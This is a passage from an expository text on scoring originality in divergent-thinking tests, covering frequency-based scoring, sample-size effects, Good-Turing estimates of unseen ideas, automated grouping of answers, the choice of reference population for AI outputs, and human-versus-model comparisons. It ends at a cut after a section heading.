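Under the uniqueness rule, a person who suggests the drum earns a point only if nobody else in the sample does. If a share p of the population would give the answer and the sample has N people, the chance of this is

P(unique) = (1 − p)^(N − 1)

If p = .01, the probability that nobody else in the sample gives the same answer is .61 in a sample of 50, .14 in a sample of 200, and about 1 in 23,000 in a sample of 1,000. The expected score therefore falls as the sample grows, even though the idea is equally rare. Silvia and colleagues call this the large-sample penalty, and add that a huge sample might contain no unique answers, so everybody would score zero. Larger samples normally improve a measurement, so this is a serious defect in a test that schools might give to thousands of children.

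The penalty arises because the threshold for uniqueness falls as the sample grows. As *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests* points out, an answer earns its point if its frequency is below 2/N, which is 10% in a sample of 20 and 1% in a sample of 200. A fixed limit of 5% instead becomes more accurate with a larger sample. The person with the drum passes it with probability .91 in a sample of 50 and almost certainly in a sample of 200. This advantage disappears in samples of 21 to 40 people, where only a unique answer can fall below 5%, so the two rules give identical scores.

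Even with a fixed limit, a scorer needs a large sample to tell which answers fall below it. Suppose 2% of a sample gave an answer. *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests* calculates that the sample must have at least 200 people before a scorer can rule out, with 95% confidence, that 5% or more of the population would give it. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion needs 259 people. Answers closer to the limit require much larger samples. By the same reasoning, it would take about 2,700 people to show that an answer with a true frequency of 4% is below 5%. A scorer has to make such decisions for hundreds of answers at once.

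Small samples also make rare answers look too common, because the count includes the person who gave the answer. In a sample of 50, every answer given has a frequency of at least 2%. If someone gives an answer that 4% of the population would give, its expected frequency in that sample is 5.9%, and it exceeds the 5% limit 59% of the time. Scorers can avoid this by counting only the other people, or by using frequencies from a separate norm group, as Torrance did.

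### How reliable is the frequency of one answer?

Forthmann and colleagues were the first to measure this precision for single answers, using the 900 different paperclip, garbage-bag and rope ideas from their 202 people. These people had two and a half minutes per object and instructions to be creative. The analysis uses a one-parameter logistic model, which psychologists normally apply to exams. There it predicts whether a pupil will answer a question correctly from the ability of the pupil and the easiness of the question. Here, answers take the place of questions, and an "easy" answer is one that many people think of:

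P(person v gives answer i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ + θᵥ))

βᵢ describes how readily answer i comes to people in general, and θᵥ how many answers person v tends to give. If the two add up to 0, the person has a 50% chance of giving the answer. If they add up to −4.6, the chance is 1%.

Each estimate of βᵢ has a standard error, SE. Its reliability compares that error with s², the variance of the β values across all answers:

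reliability = 1 − SE² / s²

A reliability of 1 would mean no error, and a reliability near 0 would mean that the estimates give almost no information about which answers are more common. For the paperclip, the average squared error was .32 and the variance .95, so the overall reliability was .66. To see how reliability depends on sample size, Forthmann and colleagues drew random samples of 50, 100 and 150 people from their data, 100 samples of each size, and fitted the model again.

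| People in the sample | Paperclip | Garbage bag | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | .14 | .03 | .12 |
| 100 | .47 | .39 | .47 |
| 150 | .59 | .54 | .60 |
| All (201 or 202) | .66 | .62 | .67 |

With 50 people, the response frequencies are almost pure noise. Wallach and Kogan's sample of 151 children would give a reliability of about .6, which Forthmann and colleagues consider unacceptable. They estimate that good reliability, above .80, would take 300 to 400 people. For smaller studies, they suggest using frequencies from a large norm group, human ratings, or semantic distance.

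The garbage bag did worst because its answers were the most varied, with 340 different ideas compared with 262 for the paperclip. More open tasks, such as listing the consequences of an imaginary event, probably need larger samples. Giving people more time may not help, since later answers tend to be more unusual and so harder to estimate. Testing more people is probably a better use of effort.

These averages combine very different reliabilities for common and rare answers. Reliability was as high as .98 for the most common paperclip use but only about .50 for unique answers, the only ones that uniqueness scoring credits. In a sample of 200, the standard error for an answer with a true frequency of 30% is 3.2 percentage points, about a tenth of that frequency. For a true frequency of 1%, it is 0.7 points, or 70% of the frequency. An error of 0.7 points barely changes the score under the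 1 − f rule, but under a rule with cutoffs it can determine whether the answer gets any credit.

The figure of 300 to 400 is a rough guide because it extrapolates beyond the 202 people in the data. For all three objects, the model also predicted fewer unique answers than people gave, so it fits worst for the answers where precision matters most. The figure applies to the frequency of a single answer rather than to a person's overall score. Someone who gives seven uses for a paperclip is scored from seven frequencies, whose errors partly cancel out.

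### Estimating what the sample missed

A sample of answers is always incomplete, but the rare answers in it can indicate how many are missing. Biologists faced the same problem when they caught butterflies and wanted to know how many species they had not yet caught. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how the statisticians Efron and Thisted treated Shakespeare's words as species to study the words he knew but never used. In both cases, the species or words that occur only once or twice provide most of the information about those that don't occur at all.

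The standard method comes from the British codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and Good published it in 1953. Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025). One justification goes as follows. Pick one of the n answers in a sample at random and take it out. The remaining answers lack that idea only if it occurred once. If f₁ ideas occurred once, the chance of this is f₁/n, so

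chance that the next answer is new ≈ f₁ / n

For the paperclip, 113 of the 1,401 answers from 202 people were ideas that occurred only once, which suggests that 8.1% of further answers, or about one in twelve, would be uses nobody had yet given. The same calculation gives 9.6% for the garbage bag and 6.8% for the rope.

The estimate assumes that the answers are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. For that case, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee from earlier statistical work. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

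1/n + 2.42 √(ln 80 / n)

For 1,401 answers, the error bound is 13.6 percentage points, which is more than the estimate itself. The usual error is smaller, because the bound has to hold for every possible distribution.

Answers to the Alternative Uses Task are not independent, because people avoid repeating themselves and one idea often leads to the next. Removing a whole person instead of a single answer avoids this problem. The 202 people gave 113 unique answers, or 0.56 each, so one more person should add about 0.56 new ideas. People gave 6.9 answers on average, so the share of new ideas is again 8%. This version assumes only that people are independent of one another and that the next person comes from the same population, which in this study was mostly university students.

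The missing 8% of answers may contain a much larger share of all possible ideas, because each missing idea is rare. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, use a formula from ecology to estimate how many pieces of useful prompt wording their searches have missed. It puts the number of unseen items at no less than about

f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

where f₂ is the number of items that occurred exactly twice. If 50 of the paperclip ideas had occurred twice, for example, there would be at least 124 unseen ideas on top of the 262 seen ones.

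A simpler formula divides the number of seen ideas by the share of answers they cover. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) uses it as part of its method. For the paperclip, it gives 262 / .919 = 285 ideas, only 23 of them unseen. The formula is accurate only if unseen ideas are on average as common as seen ones, which is unlikely, so the true number is probably higher.

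Good and Turing's method can also correct the frequencies of the ideas that did appear. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) notes that the correction helps most with rare items and does worse than plain frequencies for common ones. A scorer might therefore use it for answers that one or two people gave and use plain frequencies for popular answers.

### When an AI answer is missing from the human sample

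If a language model suggests a paperclip use that none of the 202 people gave, the idea gets the highest possible score under every frequency rule, even though it may be fairly ordinary. An idea that 1% of people would have is missing from 13% of samples of 200, and an idea that 0.1% would have is missing from 82%. If an answer is absent from a sample of 202 people, a researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1.5% of the population would give it, which could still be almost 15,000 people in a city of a million adults.

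The Good-Turing estimate is a better baseline than zero. About 8% of another student's answers would be missing from the paperclip list, so a model with 8% of its answers missing is no more novel by this measure than that student. Researchers can check this baseline directly by setting aside some of the people and scoring them against the rest in the same way as the model. The model and the people set aside should give the same number of answers.

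Samples of a model's own answers are incomplete too. McCabe and colleagues study questions with right answers, where wide variation in a model's replies is a sign that it may be wrong. Researchers often take only ten replies per question and sort them by meaning. If the frequencies of the meanings follow a simple Zipf curve, in which a few are common and most are rare, ten replies will probably miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four meanings. Entropy, the usual measure of variation, then comes out too low. When they corrected it for unseen meanings, it came closer to a reference value based on 100 replies, for all five models and all four sets of questions they tried. A related method in *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) helped most when there were the fewest replies.

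Independent samples are easier to get from a model than from people. Replies from separate chats with the same prompt and settings are practically independent, but twenty ideas from one chat are not, because the earlier ideas influence the later ones. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own study, where each source supplied its items in a single batch.

If a model answers a creative prompt with ten stories and no two count as the same, f₁ equals n, and the formula gives a 100% chance that the next story will be new. The sample then can't show whether the model can write fifty different stories or fifty thousand. In such cases, McCabe and colleagues use an estimate based on how similar the replies are to one another.

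### Which answers count as the same?

All of these counts depend on which differently worded answers the scorer treats as the same idea. Silvia and colleagues ask whether "make a brick path" is the same as "make a brick sidewalk". Suppose that in a sample of 100 people, four write the first answer and four write the second. If the scorer keeps them separate, each answer has a frequency of 4% and earns a point under the 5% rule. If the scorer merges them, the frequency is 8% and none of the eight people earns a point.

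Grouping also affects the estimate of unseen ideas. If a scorer had split 20 paperclip ideas, each shared by two people, into 40 single-person ideas, the number of ideas that occurred once would have risen from 113 to 153, and the estimated chance of a new answer from 8.1% to 10.9%. Finer groups make everybody look more original and the sample look less complete. Forthmann and colleagues point out that they also lower reliability, because they create more unique answers.

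Supporters of frequency scoring value it as objective because it replaces opinions with counts. Silvia and colleagues reply that anyone who drops, pools or compares answers is acting as a rater. For example, researchers commonly throw out bizarre answers, and someone has to decide which answers are bizarre. When one person makes all these decisions, nobody can measure how much that person's judgment influences the scores.

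In their study of precision, Forthmann and colleagues had one author group all the answers. That author ignored differences that don't affect the function, so drinking milk and drinking juice would count as one use for a cup. The researchers doubt that relying on one person changed their conclusions, but recommend that two people do the grouping in future and settle disagreements by discussion.

Scores can depend heavily on who groups the answers. *MUSESCORER* (Bangash, Veera and colleagues, 2025) analyses the uses 109 people suggested for five objects, about 1,140 ideas per object. Two trained research assistants separately grouped all the ideas under the same published rules. One made an average of 400 groups per object and the other 231. They mostly agreed on which ideas belonged near each other, but the first split them more finely. The researchers then scored each person twice, once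 with each assistant's groups, giving each idea up to three points for rarity and averaging over the person's ideas. The two sets of scores correlated at .77, so they shared only about 59% of their variance, although the answers and the scoring rule were identical.

### MuseRAG

Grouping thousands of answers by hand is slow and tiring, so Bangash and colleagues automated it. They called their system MuseRAG in an early version of the paper, *MUSERAG* (2025), and later renamed it MuseScorer. It handles one idea at a time:

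1. A program searches the existing groups for the ten closest in meaning to the new idea, using semantic distance.
2. A language model reads the idea and the descriptions of those ten groups, and decides whether the idea is a rewording of one of them.
3. If it is, the program adds the idea to that group. If not, the idea starts a new group and its wording becomes the group's description.

The search keeps the prompts short. An earlier prototype showed the model every group each time, which became unworkable beyond about 150 groups. Semantic distance alone is not enough for the final decision, because different uses can be worded similarly and the same use can be worded very differently. Conventional clustering programs, which rely on such distances, produced between 588 and 838 groups per object, far more than either assistant did.

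The table compares the groupings. Grouping agreement is 0 when the groupings match no better than chance and 1 when they are identical. Score agreement is the correlation between people's originality scores. All three language models gave a short reason for each decision.

| Who or what did the grouping | Groups per object | Grouping agreement with assistant 1 | Grouping agreement with assistant 2 | Score agreement with assistant 1 | Score agreement with assistant 2 |
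|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1 | 400 | – | .66 | – | .77 |
| Assistant 2 | 231 | .66 | – | .77 | – |
| MuseRAG with Llama 3.3 | 465 | .59 | .57 | .89 | .76 |
| MuseRAG with Qwen3 | 462 | .56 | .54 | .79 | .74 |
| MuseRAG with Phi-4 | 255 | .54 | .56 | .78 | .67 |
| Clustering program with the best grouping agreement | 588 | .39 | .36 | .73 | .65 |

With Llama 3.3, the system agreed with each assistant's scores about as well as the assistants agreed with each other, or better, so it could reasonably replace one human grouper. Bangash and colleagues emphasise the .89 agreement with the first assistant, but the .76 with the second is just as relevant, since neither assistant's groups are the correct ones. Only one of their five datasets, with 109 of the 1,143 people, came with human groupings, so the evidence is narrower than the total suggests.

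Two sets of scores can correlate highly even when one is consistently higher than the other. The scores from Llama 3.3's groups and from the first assistant's differed by 1.42 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 15. About 95% of the differences should fall within the limits of agreement, which are the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. The average always lies within these limits, so this isn't the good sign that Bangash and colleagues take it to be. Here the limits run from −2.94 to 0.09, so nearly everybody's score shifted in the same direction. The system's scores are probably the higher ones, because its groups are finer. This shift doesn't matter for ranking people within one study. But if researchers grouped human answers by hand and a model's answers with MuseRAG, the model could gain more than a point from the change of method alone.

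The finer groups may come from the prompt, which counts an idea as a match only if it is a "very obviously rephrased version" of an existing one and treats a "slightly different" idea as new. If the search fails to find the right group, the idea starts a duplicate group and looks rarer than it is. If the model puts an idea in the wrong group, the idea looks more common than it is. Processing the ideas in three random orders gave similar results. The system also can't correct for a small sample. With 109 people, only a unique answer can earn the full three points, and unique answers have the least reliable frequencies.

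Bangash and colleagues checked the groupings only on short answers written by people. AI answers tend to be longer, and an extra detail could make a familiar idea "slightly different" enough to be put in its own group. Longer answers would then get higher rarity scores even if no judge preferred them. Grouping human and AI answers together would at least treat both the same way. Cutting every answer to its core idea before grouping, as Domanti and colleagues did, should reduce the effect of length.

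## Which population should an AI system be compared with?

Researchers compare an AI system with unaided people, other models, existing text, or its own earlier output. "Novel" means something different in each case, so the right choice depends on the purpose of the measurement. An advertiser wants ideas that few customers would think of. The editor of a magazine that receives many AI-written stories may want one that other models wouldn't write, whereas an inventor needs something nobody has published. A user who has rejected ten suggestions wants an eleventh that differs from them.

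One answer can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a model is asked for uses for a brick and replies "grind it up and mix the dust with egg yolk to make red paint". The counts in this table are invented.

| Population | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 200 adults | 2 had the idea | Rare |
| 200 painters | 40 had the idea | Common |
| 210 answers from 21 other models | 63 contain the idea | Common |
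| Existing text | Painting manuals describe it, but in other words | Old idea, new wording |
| The model's own last 50 answers | None mentions paint | New |

All five verdicts can be true at once, so a claim that the answer is novel means little until it names the population.

### Unaided people

An answer is novel relative to a group of people if few of them would give it, so its novelty depends on which group is chosen. Of the 100 crowd workers who described alien creatures for Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 58 lived in South Africa and 27 in the United Kingdom, and 20 had already taken part in a study about imaginary aliens. AlienBench scores each creature against a fixed list of features, so the makeup of this group affects only the human average. If AlienBench instead scored creatures by how rare their features were among these workers' answers, the makeup of the group would affect every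 model's score too.

Expertise matters in the same way. Brick-dust paint may surprise most adults but be obvious to a painter. In *Cross-Cultural Differential Item Functioning in the PISA 2022 Creative Thinking Assessment*, Cen, Bokhove and McIntyre cite earlier research in which people's experience explained about 65% of the variance in originality. A model that answers a chemistry question with a standard laboratory technique will look highly original compared with psychology students. A fair comparison for research ideas needs researchers from the same field, who are much harder to recruit than students.

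Culture and language are harder to handle, because a test may have to compare people from many countries on one scale. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, tried this in 2022 with a creative thinking test in 64 countries and economies. According to the OECD's *PISA 2022 Results (Volume III)*, an answer is original if relatively few other students doing the same task suggest the same idea.

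Scorers, however, use a guide that lists the conventional themes for each task, much as Torrance's manual lists common answers, rather than counting answers. One task asks for a dialogue between the Sun and the Earth. One conventional theme is heat, weather and seasons, and the other is environmental damage. Another task asks for the plot of a book called "2983". Stories about humanity's future in that year are conventional, as are stories in which the number identifies a person, place or object. A story that uses the number as a code to unlock a device is unconventional. A conventional theme earns partial credit, or full credit if the student treats it in an innovative way.

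A shared list is fair only if the same ideas are common everywhere. The guide gives love and friendship as examples of original themes for the Sun and the Earth. If most students in one country wrote about love, they would all get full credit for an idea that is common there.

Cen and colleagues looked for uneven results of this kind among 137,851 students, whose countries they sorted into ten cultural clusters, such as Anglo and Confucian Asia. For each of 30 tasks, they checked whether students with the same overall level of creative thinking were more likely to do well in some clusters than in others. They were in 25 of the tasks, with no simple divide between East and West. This doesn't prove that originality was scored unfairly, because some tasks instead test whether a student can produce varied ideas or improve an existing one, and an unfamiliar scenario or an awkward answer format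 could produce the same pattern. Cen and colleagues treat the result as a reason to inspect the tasks.

A later project rescored answers from 14 countries and economies, using judges who were fluent in the local culture. The results, in the OECD's *Seven questions about creativity and creative thinking*, suggest that many common ideas are common across borders. In two problem-solving tasks, the five most frequent types of idea made up over 60% of all ideas, and students in different countries tended to think of similar ones. Ideas varied more between countries in the harder task, which was about science. One international population may therefore work for some tasks and not for others. (Rarity was also a poor guide to quality here. Students whose ideas followed common themes scored higher overall than those with unusual kinds of ideas.)

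A mismatch with the reference population is more likely for language models because their training text comes from many countries. A model scored against students from one country can earn originality points for ideas that are commonplace in another. Age differences have a similar effect. A joke common among eight-year-olds may be missing from a sample of adults' responses, and a model that repeats it will look inventive.

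### Norms that grow old

Even a well-chosen population goes out of date. In *The Creativity Crisis*, Kim (2011) studied scores on the drawing version of the Torrance tests from 272,599 people, whom the publisher tested in six rounds between 1966 and 2008. After each new round, the publisher renormed the test, updating the average scores used to judge whether a person's total is high or low, but it did not update the list of common answers. Scorers in 2008 still used the list from 1984, and Kim wrote in 2011 that it remained in use.

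One activity asks people to turn pairs of parallel lines into pictures. A mobile phone was an unusual thing to draw in 1984, so it isn't on the list of common drawings, and a child who drew one in 2011 still earned a point for originality. Average originality fell from 14.69 in 1990 to 14.14 in 1998, then barely changed, reaching 14.25 in 2008. Kim argues that the real decline was larger because using the old list inflated the later scores.

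That argument covers only one of two errors. The other is that some pictures that were common in 1984 must since have become rare, yet they still earn no points. Nobody can tell which error is larger without counting the answers again. A model scored against an old list gets the same benefit as the child with the phone, because its training data include many objects and habits that are newer than the list.

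### Other models

When the population consists of other models, an answer is novel if those models would not give it. This is useful to someone who wants text that stands out from AI-written text in general. The most detailed method of this kind is *GENIE* (2026), which researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and New York University built to show in which respects a story is new. One of their prompts is "Write a story about a dinosaur and a computer", and the procedure runs as follows:

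1. **Features.** The researchers asked a language model ten times which features matter in creative writing, and grouped its replies. They settled on six: characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style.
2. **Questions.** For each prompt, a model writes about 17 questions that a story might answer, such as where it takes place. It drops yes-or-no and subjective questions and assigns each of the rest to one feature.
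3. **Answers.** Another model reads every story and answers the questions briefly.
4. **Dissimilarity.** The same model rates how similar the tested story's answer is to the answer from each story in the population, on a four-point scale. The program averages the dissimilarities.

For one question, the novelty score is

novelty = (1/m) × Σ [1 − similarity(a, aⱼ)]

where a is the tested story's answer, aⱼ is the answer from story j in the population, and m is the number of stories in the population. The score for a feature is the average over its questions. GENIE reports six separate scores, so a story can have an unusual setting and an ordinary plot.

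This formula would be identical to the 1 − f rule if similarity could only be 1 for the same answer and 0 for a different one. GENIE also allows values in between, so nobody has to decide whether "a museum in the future" and "a ruined museum" count as one setting or two. The ratings still depend on judgment. Two human annotators who rated 3,000 pairs of answers agreed only moderately (.59, where 1 is perfect agreement), though agreement between the model and the annotators was slightly higher.

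The population contains 3,404 stories from 21 models, or about 68 for each of 50 prompts. The researchers compared this population with 4,500 stories from 18 models, mostly newer versions of the first 21. They first removed incoherent stories, which would have scored as highly novel, and they ignored questions that a story left unanswered.

The sensitivity test used a model to change one feature at a time in 100 stories, in one case retelling a story in the collective voice of some canned goods. The robustness test used the model to reword the same stories without changing their content. A good measure of new content should register the first kind of change and ignore the second. On a scale from 0 to 1, a new perspective raised the perspective score by an average of .35, and a new setting raised the setting score by .14. The other four kinds of change raised the matching score by between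 .04 and .08, while rewording moved scores by only about .01. The features are not fully separate, however. When the model changed a story's characters or style, some other feature's score rose more than the intended one.

These tests show that GENIE detects changes in content and is mostly unaffected by changes in wording. The human annotators checked the individual steps and the edits but did not rate novelty, so the tests don't show whether readers would find the changed stories more novel.

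GENIE also includes a comparison with a mismatched population. It tested verbalized sampling, a prompting method that asks a model for several answers together with their probabilities. This appeared to improve novelty more than any other method tested, but the resulting stories averaged 98 words, against 488 in the population. The answers to many questions about a story change just because it is only two or three sentences long, and GENIE concludes that the comparison isn't representative.

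A population of models has further weaknesses. Ten versions of one company's model would make that company's habits look universal. Each new generation of models changes what is common, perhaps faster than people's tastes change. A high score is also weak evidence that people would find the work novel. A plain story about a boring day at work might score well because models seldom write one, though many people could.

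### Existing text

If the population is a large collection of text, researchers usually compare wording. They calculate the share of an answer's n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) that never occur in the collection. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) explains the method with letters in place of words. If the reference text contains "llo" and every letter except y, then in the string "lloyd", one of the five single letters is new, as are two of the four pairs, two of the three triples, and both sequences of four. Longer sequences are more likely to be new, so a novelty figure can't be interpreted without knowing n.

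A novelty score also means little without the name of the collection used for comparison. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checked human-written solutions to practical problems, such as how to finish a job with the wrong tools, against two collections used to train language models. The table shows the share of sequences in the solutions that each collection lacked.

| Collection | 4 words | 5 words | 6 words |
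|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 35.9% | 60.1% | 80.3% |
| The Pile | 48.2% | 74.8% | 90.5% |

The solutions are the same in both rows. They look more original against the Pile, probably because it is much smaller than Dolma.

Random words would do even better, so some researchers combine this share with a rating of quality. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, the later version of the same paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses the harmonic mean:

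novelty = 2 × O × Q / (O + Q)

O is the share of n-grams that are absent from the model's training text, and Q is quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Both have to be high for the score to be high. Gibberish with O = .9 and Q = .1 scores .18, whereas an ordinary average would give it .50. A fluent copy with O = .1 and Q = .9 also scores .18.

In the earlier version, the language model GPT-4o rated quality, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at .53 to .62, depending on the task. The combined score therefore has the weaknesses of AI judges. It can also rise when only quality improves. The ICLR version found that larger models and models trained further after pretraining were more novel, and attributed these gains to quality, though better base models of the same size did produce more unseen wording. Clever prompting had much less effect and often increased originality while lowering quality.

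The Creativity Index uses the web as its population. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, designed it to measure how much of a text one could assemble from snippets that are already online. For a given length L, they calculate U(L), the share of a text's words that don't belong to any sequence of L or more words found on the web. The index adds up these shares over a range of lengths:

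Creativity Index = Σ U(L)

Suppose a ten-word sentence has only one match of five words or more, and that match is six words long. For L = 5 and L = 6, four of the ten words lie outside the match, so U is .4. For L = 7, the match is too short to count, so U is 1. The sum of U over these three lengths is 1.8. A stricter version also counts close paraphrases as matches.

Measured against 900 million web documents, professional writers and historical speakers scored on average 66.2% higher than models of the time, such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. This result may not hold for current models. When scoring human texts, Lu and colleagues removed documents from the reference population that copied, quoted or cited the text. Otherwise, Hemingway's novels would score zero because they are on the web.

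Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers can compare a model's output with its training data only for a few open models and need a substitute for the rest. GPT-4 learned partly from private and more recent text missing from Lu and colleagues' web collection, so they compared its output with text written by three other models. Its score therefore measures how much its text differs from that of other models, rather than how new it is to the web.

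Using different text collections can even lead to opposite conclusions. Lu and colleagues found that training on human preferences lowered the Creativity Index by an average of 30.1%. Padmakumar and colleagues compared the open model OLMo-7B before and after such training and found more unseen wording afterwards. In poetry, the share of unseen five-word sequences rose from 41% to 71%. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the studies' different results may come from the population, since they searched the model's own training text and Lu and colleagues searched the web. Both results could be right, because a model might copy less from its training text while writing more phrases that are common online. But the two studies also used different models and tasks, and Padmakumar and colleagues compared only one pair of models.

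The topic of the reference texts matters too. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, score short Persian literary texts against the whole collection and against texts on the same topic, such as love or despair. A line that compares someone's eyes to the sea could be unusual in the whole collection but a cliché among the texts about love.

### Why new wording need not be a new idea

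The brick-dust answer in the opening example has new wording, but painters had the idea long ago. The Rusty-DAWG paper treats verbatim novelty as an upper limit on novelty of meaning. Copying a sentence usually copies its idea too, but a text can contain only old ideas without copying any sentences. A translation or thorough paraphrase of a famous story could score as almost entirely new.

GENIE's robustness test shows how large this effect can be. The test used a version of the Creativity Index calculated against GENIE's population of stories instead of the web. Rewording a story raised the index by .12 on average, but giving it a new plot or setting raised it by only .09.

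New wording may also be bad. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions from *New Yorker* fiction and from AI-written passages. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense by itself and suited its context. For the quarter of expressions with the most unusual word sequences, the writers judged the expression not creative about 91% of the time. For example, they judged that "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", GPT-5's description of a character praying, did not work in context.

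The 91% figure is less bad than it sounds, because the writers marked only about 7% of all expressions as original. An increase of one standard deviation in how unusual the wording was roughly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative. However, in the stories by the open models OLMo and OLMo-2, but not in the human stories, more unusual expressions were also less likely to fit their context.

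Saakyan and colleagues also found that about a quarter of creative expressions had less unusual wording than the average expression. "Even when you're here, you're not here" is close to phrases that many people have written, but one of the writers admired how it conveyed the distance between a couple. The upper limit therefore isn't strict, because a common phrase can have a new effect in the right context, and a search for word sequences will miss it.

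### The system's own earlier output

Comparing a system with its own record counts an answer as novel if the system has not produced it before. This comparison needs no human sample or access to training data, and it suits a user who wants a new suggestion or an experimenter who runs a system for weeks. The record must be complete, because a system that deletes its old answers can repeat them and still score well. The first answer in a new record always counts as novel, even if it is ordinary.

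An answer can be new for one system and still be what any other system would say. GENIE tested a method that shows a model its own earlier story and asks for a different one. Compared with the population of other models, the second stories scored only .01 to .03 higher than the first on each feature. Prompting a model to depart from its last story evidently does little to make the new one differ from other models' stories.

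### When AI answers enter the population

The four populations are becoming harder to keep apart, because people now use AI and publish what it writes. Suppose a share c of a human sample gets its answers from a language model. If unaided people give an idea with probability p and the model gives it with probability q, the expected frequency in the sample is

f = (1 − c)p + cq

In the opening example, 1% of adults thought of brick-dust paint, while it made up 30% of the models' answers. If a fifth of the sample each copied one answer from such models, the idea's frequency would be .8 × .01 + .2 × .30 = 6.8%. In a sample of 200, about 14 people would appear to have had the idea instead of two, and it would no longer count as novel under a 5% threshold. A model would lose credit for its most common answers, and so would any person who thought of the paint independently.

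Copied answers also distort comparisons between people's average score and a model's. If a fifth of the people submit typical model answers and the scoring stays the same, a true gap of one point shrinks to 0.8 points, whether the people or the model scored higher. Both errors can occur in one study, since the same crowd workers often supply the frequencies and the human average.

Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen told their participants not to consult AI tools or search the web, but there is no way to confirm from an instruction alone that people obeyed it. Researchers could remove answers that closely resemble a model's, but they might also remove honest participants' ordinary ideas. They could supervise participants in person, which makes large samples expensive. Or they could use older data, such as the paperclip answers that Forthmann and colleagues published in 2020, before chatbots became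 popular. That sample contains no chatbot answers, but it becomes outdated, as Torrance's list does.

The same formula also describes a real change in what people think of. If a fifth of adults have read about brick-dust paint in a chatbot's reply and later recall it as often as the models suggest it, then 6.8% of all adults really would suggest it. A popular model can thus make its own best ideas common by spreading them. A sample that includes these adults accurately shows which ideas are rare today, but it is the wrong sample for finding out what people would think of without AI.

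Text collections also change as AI writing spreads across the web. A later collection will contain more of the phrases that models often use, so new text in that style will score lower for novelty, and unaided writers with different habits may look more original. Lu and colleagues could remove copies of Hemingway from their collection because they knew what to search for. Removing a model's influence would be far harder, because its phrases appear in millions of documents that don't name it. Researchers can at least use a collection that predates the text they are scoring, and report its date.

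A fixed standard, such as AlienBench's list of Earth-like features, avoids the problem but doesn't measure how common an idea is.

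## Do AI systems give more original answers than people?

On the usual tests of divergent thinking, recent language models tend to score above the average person, but most of the highest scores still come from people. Whether models lead, and by how much, depends on whom the researchers recruited, what instructions they gave and how they scored the answers. A lead also means less for a model than for a group of people, because hundreds of results may come from a single model.

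### GPT-3, GPT-4 and the classic tests

In 2022, Stevenson and colleagues compared GPT-3 with 42 psychology students on the Alternative Uses Task. The students' answers were more original and surprising, and GPT-3's were more useful.

A year later, Koivisto and Grassini (2023) found the opposite in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, which compared 256 people with ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Copy.ai, a writing tool based on GPT-3. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had 30 seconds per object to think of creative uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. Each chatbot responded to the same four objects in 11 separate sessions.

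Without limits, the chatbots would have written more and longer answers than people. Koivisto and Grassini therefore asked them for one to six ideas at a time, to match the numbers people gave, and limited each idea to three words. They also deleted "DIY" from phrases like "DIY cat bed" because it raised the semantic distance without changing the idea.

Six raters, who didn't know that some answers came from AI, gave the chatbots an average of 2.91 out of 5 and the people 2.47. Semantic distance also favoured the chatbots, by .95 to .91. When only the best idea for each object counted, the ratings were 3.61 and 3.18. (Each extra idea went with a best rating about 0.14 points higher. The paper first reported a decrease, because of a coding error that Koivisto and Grassini (2024), in *Author Correction*, put right.)

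The title refers to the single highest scores. There were eight of these, one for each combination of four objects and two scoring methods, and people got six. This is weak evidence that the best people are better than the chatbots, because there were 256 people and only 33 chatbot sessions. If people and chatbots had been equally original, each top score would have had an 89% chance (256/289) of going to a person, and people would have got about seven of the eight.

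Also in 2023, Guzik, Byrge and Gilde gave ChatGPT-4 a task from the Torrance tests and had scorers at STS, the publisher, mark its answers in the standard way. They compared the results with those of 24 undergraduates and with data from schools, according to an overview in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026). ChatGPT-4 scored in the top 1% for both originality and fluency. The two scores are closely linked, because Torrance's originality score rises with the number of answers, and a chatbot can easily write more answers than a person.

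Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, removed that advantage by pairing 151 people from Prolific with 151 GPT-4 sessions and asking each session for as many ideas as its paired person had given. GPT-4's answers still had higher semantic distance, .84 to .79 for a fork and .79 to .68 for a rope. GPT-4 also scored higher when asked to imagine what would happen if people no longer needed sleep, or if they walked on their hands.

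Hubert and colleagues matched the number of answers but not their length. GPT-4's answers averaged 15 words and people's averaged three, which may have affected the semantic distances. On the Divergent Association Task, GPT-4 averaged 84.6 and people averaged 77.0. Length can't explain that difference, because GPT-4 and people each listed ten nouns.

### Comparisons with thousands of people

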